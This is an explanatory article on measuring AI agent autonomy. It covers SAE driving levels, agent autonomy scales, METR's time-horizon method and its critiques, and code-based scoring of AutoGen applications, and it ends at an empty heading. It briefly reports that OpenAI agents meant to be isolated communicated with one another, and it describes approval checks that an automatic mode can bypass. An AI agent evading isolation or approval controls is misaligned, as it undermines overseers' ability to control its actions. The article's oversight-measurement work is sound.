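# Measuring the autonomy of AI agents instead of assigning autonomy levels

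## Autonomy levels and the case for measurement

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a calendar. Agents differ widely in how much they do without a person, and developers and regulators need a way to describe the difference. They often use autonomy levels, which are numbered categories on a scale from full human control to full independence. Engineers drew up the best-known such scale for cars, and researchers have since written many versions for AI agents. Others have tried to measure agents instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete and calls the result the model's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues score an agent by reading the code that runs it.

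### Agents and orchestration code

For example, a user might ask a restaurant-booking agent for a table for four on Friday evening. The model can only produce text, so it writes a search request in a fixed format, and separate software runs the search and returns the results. The model then picks a restaurant and writes a booking request, which the software can submit immediately or hold until the user approves it. This software is the orchestration code, which some researchers call scaffolding. It passes inputs to the model, runs the tools and determines when a person can intervene or approve an action. Because the developer writes this code, the developer can use the same model and require approval for every action or for none.

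Most definitions of an AI agent include autonomy, but researchers still disagree about what else a system needs to count as one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and use of tools. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and found autonomy in all of them, but no standard way in the field to classify or measure it.

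### The driving levels

The levels for cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, a global association of engineers, first issued in 2014 and has since revised. The six levels differ in who drives, who takes over when something fails, and in which conditions the system works.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
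|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | User, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
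| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does. At Level 2 it handles both, while the driver still watches the road. From Level 3 up the system does all the driving while it is on. A Level 3 feature for traffic jams may return control to the user, who has to be ready to respond. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready. If the user is asleep when the motorway ends, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the limits on conditions, so the system can drive wherever a typically skilled driver could. One car may offer features at several levels, so the level describes the feature in use, not the car.

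SAE International cautions that its levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International says no complete set of tests could confirm that level. If someone falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature, they have misused it, but it is still a Level 3 feature. A Level 4 feature also stays at Level 4 when a test driver supervises it in road trials.

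SAE International also calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". They describe different divisions of labour between person and machine without ranking them by merit or sophistication, and there is no Level 2.5. Shuttles on enclosed courses at airports have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that can handle open roads and bad weather needs much better technology. A lower level can require better technology because the level number covers both the system's share of the driving and the conditions in which it drives.

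People rank the levels anyway, as Kim, Novakazi and colleagues observe in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), a review of the SAE scheme. They say the scheme gives experts a shared vocabulary, but its middle levels, where the cars on sale fall, are confusing. In a survey they cite, 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, though no car with a Level 3 system had yet reached the European market. Product names and advertising encourage the same mistake, so the levels may not be to blame.

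### Levels for AI agents

Numbered scales of automation are older than the SAE driving levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. But several recent schemes for agents start from the driving levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt them into a scale from A.0, where the system acts only as its user dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. *Data Agents* (2026) applies six levels to agents that work with databases. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the need for supervision, but moving from Level 4 to Level 5 adds the ability to invent new methods of data science, so the scale measures different things at different points.

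Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid that mixture by basing every level on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that the developer can choose the level, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and give the agent the same request at all five levels, asking for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

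At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, but the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work and asks for advice, while the user can comment or pause it but may not be able to take control. At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when it needs a password, help with an obstacle it cannot get past or permission for a consequential step. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and the agent delivers a finished report.

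The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is small, since agents at both levels ask the user questions. In Feng and colleagues' example of writing a report, a Level 3 agent may ask what the user wants the report to contain, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. In June 2025, they placed Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4.

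Other frameworks also use these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses them to help classify companies' in-house agents by risk. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts them and adds a separate five-level scale for what an agent's actions can reach. This second scale fills a gap, because we can work out from the user's role who must approve deleting a file, but not whether anyone can recover it.

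### One word, several rankings

An agent's level depends heavily on which scheme is used. Cihon and colleagues compare several in an appendix, including three for AI. Simmler and Frischknecht rank systems by human oversight. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, ranks them by the range of actions they can take. The third scheme, which draws on METR's evaluations, ranks them by the length of the task.

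| Level | Human oversight | Range of actions | Time the task takes a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System advises, person decides | One call to a language model | A few minutes |
| 2 | Person approves the action | Model output at several steps that a person has fixed | Several minutes |
| 3 | Person can veto the action | Model picks one action from a fixed list | Under an hour to a few hours |
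| 4 | System acts, then informs the person | Model picks its own steps and actions from a fixed list | A day |
| 5 | System acts independently | Model picks its own steps, with no fixed list of actions | A week or a month |

If the restaurant agent books a table without asking and tells the user afterwards, it is at Level 4 for oversight. It is also at Level 4 for actions if the model works out its own steps with the tools the developer supplied. But it is at Level 1 for task length, because a person can book a table in a few minutes. An agent that reproduces the results of a machine-learning paper, a day's work on this scale, and waits for approval before every action is at Level 4 for task length and Level 2 for oversight. Which of the two agents is more autonomous depends on the column, and averaging the columns would not settle the question, because these numbers can't be meaningfully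 averaged.

### What a level leaves out

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the relevant kinds of scale in 1946, and a foot race illustrates three of them. Finishing places form an ordinal scale, because they give the order of the runners but not the size of the gaps between them. The clock times at which the runners finish form an interval scale, because the gap from 11:00 to 11:10 equals the gap from 11:10 to 11:20, though it is meaningless to call ten o'clock twice five o'clock. Running times form a ratio scale, because they have a true zero, so four hours is twice two hours. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* gives the hardness of minerals as an example of an ordinal scale, temperature in Celsius as an interval scale and length as a ratio scale. Numbers used only as names, such as those of players in a team, form a nominal scale. SAE International classes its driving levels as nominal, whereas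 Feng and colleagues describe their levels as "escalating", which makes the scale ordinal.

An ordinal scale can show that a Level 4 agent involves its user less than a Level 3 agent does, and it can give the median level of a group of agents. It does not measure how much more autonomous the Level 4 agent is, or whether the step from Level 3 to Level 4 is as large as the step from Level 2 to Level 3. So if the leading agents moved from Level 2 to Level 3 in one year and to Level 4 in the next, the levels would not show whether autonomy was increasing faster or slower than before. The scale also does not record changes within a level, since a Level 4 agent that stops for approval fifty times a day has the same rating as one that stops once a week.

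METR states its time horizon in minutes and hours, a ratio scale, so it makes sense to ask how quickly the figure doubles. Cihon and colleagues inspect an agent's code and rate its autonomy as lower, middle or higher on each attribute, which is still an ordinal scale. The improvement is that other people can read the same code and check the score, whereas a driving level rests on the manufacturer's stated intentions.

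### The case for levels

Levels still have practical advantages. A lawyer or a risk officer can learn five user roles in a few minutes. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make ease of use a founding principle of their framework for reviewing AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They warn that mixed teams of engineers and lawyers may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it, and that levels tied to particular models or benchmarks may soon go out of date.

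A developer can also choose an agent's level, for example by deciding that the user will be an approver, whereas no setting gives a model a ten-hour time horizon. Feng and colleagues list the controls each level needs, such as a way to request approval at Level 4 and an off switch at Level 5. Even for cars, where critics have had years to improve on the SAE scheme, Kim and colleagues conclude that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward".

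### Capability and granted autonomy

Much of the confusion over levels comes from using "autonomy" for two properties. Capability is what a model can do when it works without help. Granted autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the default settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, require users to approve each action. A strong model in Claude Code may be able to finish a day's work alone, but under these settings it cannot change a file until the user agrees. Feng and colleagues give the example of a weak agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background and works through large numbers of sums without asking anyone anything, so it has more granted autonomy than the strong model. If the Claude Code user turns on automatic approval, the strong model gains granted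 autonomy without any change in its capability.

Zheng and colleagues compare this to an employee who can do a job but still needs approval first. They grade capability and autonomy separately and use capability as a ceiling, so an agent at capability level 3 receives at most autonomy level 3. They also write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which fits the calculator agent but is hard to reconcile with the ceiling. Careful organisations can follow the ceiling as a rule, but it doesn't stop a developer elsewhere from building an agent on a weak model and removing every request for confirmation.

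Autonomy and capability are harder to separate in a test than in a definition. Feng and colleagues propose to run an agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement, then add involvement round by round until the agent reaches a target score. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. A weak agent would miss the target in the first round and so fail to qualify for Level 5, even if it was designed to run without ever asking the user for anything. The result would partly reflect capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to evaluate separately.

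METR's time horizon measures capability, because the model works through test tasks with no user to consult. Code inspection and usage records both measure granted autonomy. Code inspection shows the autonomy that developers have written into the orchestration code, and usage records capture the permissions that users change themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic compared its own usage records with one of METR's estimates and concluded that neither alone fully describes an agent's autonomy.

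## METR's time horizon and its doubling time

METR measures capability by giving models tasks that people have been timed completing. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. This length reflects how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can act alone. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR has since changed the tasks twice.

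### From timed tasks to a horizon

The first version of METR's task suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest tasks, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster. Software scores every answer.

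METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer. METR's researchers estimate the time when they have no successful attempt, as they did for 21 tasks in the first version.

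The model then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. The model runs inside orchestration code that METR chooses, so the result depends on both. When METR switched testing software and reran the original tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were well within the margins of error.

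METR fits a curve to each model's passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here t is the time in minutes that a human takes to do the task, and p is the probability that the model succeeds. p/(1−p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. A higher α means a more capable model. Each doubling of t lowers the logarithm of the odds by β, so a higher β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The fit finds the α and β that make the observed results most likely. Related tasks each count for less, so a family of 16 has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks.

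The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the odds are 1. Their logarithm is then zero, so log₂(t) equals α/β. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the odds are 4, so their logarithm is about 1.39.

### GPT-5 as an example

For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR first reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, which fits the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found across models. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes 2.45 doublings, over which the log odds of success fall by 1.39. β is therefore 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565, and α is about 4.01.

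With these two numbers, the formula gives a success rate for a task of any length. On a 10-minute task, GPT-5 has odds of about 8.4 to 1, or a success rate of 89%. On an eight-hour task, its success rate is 26%. GPT-5 therefore fails some tasks much shorter than its time horizon and completes some much longer ones.

The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone delegating a two-hour task can't tell from its length which third it belongs to.

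Many uses need a success rate above 50%, but horizons at higher rates are harder to measure. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR's whole collection at the time. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that even METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the fit ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Alexander Barry examined errors in the human completion times in a March 2026 note for METR, and found that correcting for them would probably lengthen the 80% horizons by about 20%.

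### How fast the horizon doubles

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon multiplies by about 3.3 each year (2^(12/7)).

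| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models from 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| November 2026, with new and harder tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January 2026 figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks. Part of the faster growth comes from the change of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new collection better but thinks its mix of difficulty is slightly different.

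These tasks also soon became too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

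The collection had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so horizons near that length depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the original curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. METR had also corrected a mistake in its fitting on 3 March, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

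In November 2026, METR replaced the May warning with measurements on new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half the original seven. This falls between the two January estimates, so it does not show that growth sped up during 2026. There is also no sign yet of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted for 2026 or 2027.

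Extending the trend into the future is riskier than measuring its slope. Moss found that exponential and faster-than-exponential growth fitted METR's earlier data equally well. Models would reach a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth were exponential, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 if it were faster. Kwa doubts that such long horizons have a clear meaning. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, and none of METR's tasks at the time did.

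### Errors in the human times

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the other 26. Barry calculated that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. A rough correction would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though Barry stresses that the size of the error is very uncertain.

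Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measured times are also unreliable. Most of the people METR timed came through its employees' professional networks, and there were only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed, so a slow worker could still earn more than a fast one. They were also new to the work. When METR tested people on problems from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained that code.

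METR acknowledges that its task times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job. It says a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. On tasks from METR's own code, the models' success matched the predictions based on contractors' times rather than those based on maintainers' times. The horizon therefore compares a model with a capable newcomer, and a maintainer might finish a "five-hour" task in under an hour.

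If every human time were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. For example, if all the times were halved, horizons of one hour and eight hours would become half an hour and four hours, which are still three doublings apart. Witkin replies that the error probably grows with the length of the task, because specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, the measured growth would be slower with more accurate human times.

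How much slower the growth would be depends on the period. Suppose specialists needed only a fifth of the recorded time on the longest tasks but all of it on the shortest. Correcting for this would remove about 2.3 doublings. The time horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes), so the seven-month doubling time would become just under nine months. It doubled only 6.5 times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), so the 131-day doubling time would become about 200 days, close to the original long-run rate. An error of this kind could therefore account for most of the apparent acceleration since 2023, but not for the growth since 2019.

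Kwa defends the long-run trend on similar grounds, since the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But Kwa passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that errors in the estimates for long tasks could distort the acceleration METR saw in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several of these worries by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the successful times indicate. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

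At the November rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in just over four months, so an error that large would shift a forecast by only that much time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower than it is, which is the opposite of the bias Witkin suspects.

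### Test tasks and real work

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic because software has to be able to score them, they involve no other people or agents, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged this and rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and no model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But models improved at a similar rate on both halves, so messiness is a better argument against taking the time horizons literally than against the trend.

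Automatic scoring can also miss faults that matter at work. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies' own data show far shorter horizons on real work.

METR's November update added tasks that software cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results matter for AI research, where someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. Developers train models by rewarding correct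 answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is harder when nobody can quickly check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks, so the November results show weaker performance on such tasks rather than a lack of progress.

Some models may also have been trained on the tasks or their solutions. Witkin estimates that about a third of the tasks in the largest part of the original collection have public solutions. For Time Horizon 1.1, Barry estimated that about 15% of all the tasks were public and recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6, the leading model, fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised the few tasks responsible for most of the drop.

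A model's horizon can be very different outside software. Kwa says horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. A horizon given in hours should therefore specify the type of task.

### Hours and capability

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve was also better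 than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

This is an example of a wider problem with AI benchmarks that Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but a small rise in the score may reflect a huge gain in capability or a trivial one. Lewis concludes that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, which would take at least an interval scale.

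Hours form a ratio scale, so METR can say that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. It doesn't follow that models become twice as capable in that time, because the hours measure the tasks rather than the models. Similarly, a climber's highest point is measured in metres, which also form a ratio scale, but the last 800 metres of Everest demand far more of the climber than the first 800 metres above sea level.

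Nguyen and Fithian offer a partial answer. They also estimated each model's ability directly from its pattern of successes, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. Equal steps on their ability scale mean equal changes in the log odds of success on a given task, so the scale shows how far apart models are as well as their order. METR's chart therefore tracks real differences in performance on its tasks, even where the label in minutes is misleading. Lewis's objection still applies to anyone who treats success on those tasks as general capability. The hours may also become harder to interpret as tasks get longer, because difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the 30-hour limit of Nguyen and Fithian's data, and a formula that assumes a straight line would not show this.

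## Scoring autonomy from an agent's code and from its use

A time horizon can't measure how much a particular agent may do without asking anyone, because developers decide much of that in the orchestration code. Cihon and colleagues score this code without running the agent. They first presented their approach at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and posted the paper online in February 2025. They developed the method on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source software for building agents, which more than 2,300 other GitHub projects used at the time.

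### Five attributes

Actions and environment determine an agent's impact, meaning what it can change and where. Orchestration, human-in-the-loop and observability determine how closely people can oversee it. Specific AutoGen settings place each attribute in one of three bands.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | What raters look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Any code | `code_execution_config` |
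| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Docker container | Internet and host machine | `use_docker`, `browser_config` |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, but with a limit | No limit | `max_rounds`, `max_consecutive_auto_reply` |
| Human-in-the-loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | `human_input_mode` |
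| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Code for logging or display |

The setting `human_input_mode` has three values, which match the bands. With `ALWAYS`, the agent asks for input after every step. With `TERMINATE`, it consults the user only about when to stop, and with `NEVER` it doesn't ask at all. An application that mixes these values across several agents is in the middle band. Even `ALWAYS` doesn't guarantee human input, because a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue if nobody answers.

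For actions, raters check whether the developer has switched code execution off. If it is still on, the agent is in the top band, because code can do almost anything a computer can. A restaurant agent that can only call a search tool and a booking tool would be in the middle band. For orchestration, a limit of one reply puts an agent in the lower band, a larger limit puts it in the middle, and no limit puts it at the top.

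The environment score depends mainly on Docker, a program that runs software in a sealed container so that it can't alter the host machine. An agent is in the top band if Docker is off. If Docker is on, the agent is in the middle band if it has browser settings and the lower band if it doesn't. This test is rough because an agent without browser settings may still be able to go online, as AutoGen's containers can reach the internet by default.

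### The pilot

Cihon and colleagues tried the method on ten applications: the five most popular projects built on AutoGen and five others they considered significant. Three researchers rated each application and then agreed on a final band for each attribute.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
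| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match if raters assigned bands at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa across all attributes was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. The kappas for environment, observability and actions were too low to count as substantial.

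The kappa for actions is low partly because the results are skewed. When eight of ten applications belong in one band, raters who guess in those proportions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which leaves little room to do better than chance. If the three raters' first scores were distributed like their final ones, a kappa of 0.30 for actions would mean that about 78% of pairs matched. The same calculation gives 80% for orchestration, which has more than twice the kappa, and 74% for observability, so raters may have disagreed most about observability rather than actions. With only ten applications, these figures are also sensitive to individual scores. A single dissenting score would lower the kappa for actions by roughly 0.2.

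Some of the disagreement came from real difficulties in scoring. Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't always show what an agent can do. Raters also struggled to tell logs that help a developer fix bugs from information that helps a user follow the agent. Cihon and colleagues write that no application scored "lower" on observability, but their results put five in that band and none in the top one. They explain the scores by saying that open-source developers value transparency, which is consistent with the results but not with that sentence.

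Applications with several agents are hard to score on human involvement. Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one agent that consults a person, while the others don't. The scoring rules would put both in the middle band, but the raters put Dream Team in the top band and GraphRAG in the bottom one. The raters may have distinguished between a person who is only a fallback and one who provides the main input, but the settings alone don't show this difference.

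The pilot also showed that defaults matter, since most developers kept AutoGen's default arrangements for human oversight. But Composio consistently overrode the default and ran code outside Docker.

### Why there is no total score

The method produces five separate ratings and no total. Each rating is on an ordinal scale, so calculating a total would require numerical values that the method doesn't provide.

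As an illustration, suppose we score the bands 1, 2 and 3 and add them up. These are the results for two applications from the pilot, GPT-Academic and AutoTx:

| | GPT-Academic | AutoTx |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3 | 2 |
| Environment | 3 | 2 |
| Orchestration | 3 | 2 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 1 | 3 |
| Observability | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |
| Total with human-in-the-loop counted twice | 13 | 14 |

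GPT-Academic is more autonomous than AutoTx if all attributes count equally, but less autonomous if human involvement counts double. The code doesn't determine which weighting is right. A regulator worried about unapproved payments might count human involvement double, while a security team worried about damage to its computers might give more weight to actions and environment.

Equal weights would not solve the problem, because we also don't know how far apart the bands are. If moving from lower to middle matters more than moving from middle to higher, we might score the bands 1, 4 and 5. GPT-Academic then totals 20 and AutoTx 21, so the order reverses without any change in the weights.

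Adding the scores also assumes that each attribute matters independently of the others. Cihon and colleagues say that impact depends on how actions and environment combine. Access to the host machine adds little risk if an agent can only talk, but a lot if it can run any code. They leave building such dependencies into the levels to future work.

AutoTx ranks above GraphRAG under any weighting because it scores at least as high on every attribute. But we need weights to rank Letta against GraphRAG. Letta is in the top band for four attributes and GraphRAG is in the bottom band for three, yet Letta scores lower on observability. For most purposes, reporting all five ratings is more useful, and it also shows a developer what to change.

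### What reading code can and can't reveal

Inspecting an agent's code is cheap because it requires no test environment or long runs. It is also safe, since an agent that isn't running can't delete files or send emails. Developers can inspect the code before release, when changing a setting is still easy, and researchers can apply the same rules to many agents. For commercial products, though, researchers need the company to share its code.

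The main weakness of code inspection is that an agent's behaviour also depends on the model, the user and the surroundings. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it misses unexpected behaviour in complex environments, adjustments an agent makes in response to its user, and the effects of outside services. A setting records what a developer intended, but the agent may behave differently. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another in July.

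The number of approvals also gives little information about what a person is approving. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer depends on which actions require approval, which their three bands don't take into account.

### AutoGen's replacement and larger studies

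The scoring rules soon went out of date. On 17 January, weeks before the paper appeared online, Microsoft (2025) announced AutoGen 0.4, a complete rewrite. In Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4*, the agent that represents the user only takes user input and no longer needs `human_input_mode` or `code_execution_config`, and a separate agent runs code. The old rules treat a missing code-execution setting as a sign of higher autonomy, so if they were applied literally, an agent built on the new version could score in the top band for actions even if it couldn't run any code.

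Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with Agent Framework, which it introduced in October 2025. According to VentureBeat, AutoGen will receive fixes but no new features. Microsoft released version 1.0 of Agent Framework in April 2026 and urged AutoGen users to switch (Microsoft, 2026). AG2, which continued AutoGen's original design, has also moved to a new framework and now gives the old code only critical and security fixes, according to its *Release History*.

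The defaults have changed as well. According to Microsoft's migration guide, AutoGen's standard assistant stops after one round of tool use unless the developer raises the limit, whereas an Agent Framework agent continues until it has an answer. Code that sets no limit therefore allows more autonomy in Agent Framework than in AutoGen. The five attributes still make sense, but someone has to rewrite the rules for each framework and update them when its defaults change.

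Cihon and colleagues hoped to score every open-source AutoGen application with the help of AI, but nobody appears to have published such a study. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by one of Cihon's co-authors, is the nearest follow-up. It used a Claude model to classify 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Tools that change something, for example by editing files or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Human experts agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, analyses or acts, and 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3, on whether it works in a restricted setting or an open one such as the web.

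Stein's study shows that AI can grade the impact side of the method at scale, though not always reliably. The study doesn't cover oversight. Stein notes that autonomy depends on how developers configure an agent rather than on its tools, and leaves measuring autonomy to later work. Downloads also show which tools developers install, not how often agents use them.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with oversight. It reviewed the code, settings and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects. In 148 of them, a model could run commands on the computer. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation control, and 103 could confine the agent to a restricted environment.

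These controls don't always cover every route to an action. In 123 projects, Dai and colleagues found that an action with a check in ordinary interactive use might also be reachable another way, such as through an automatic mode. They present these as cases to review, not confirmed faults. If approval applies in one mode but not another, a single band for human involvement can't describe the agent. Usage records are needed to find out which mode people use.

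### How long people leave Claude Code alone

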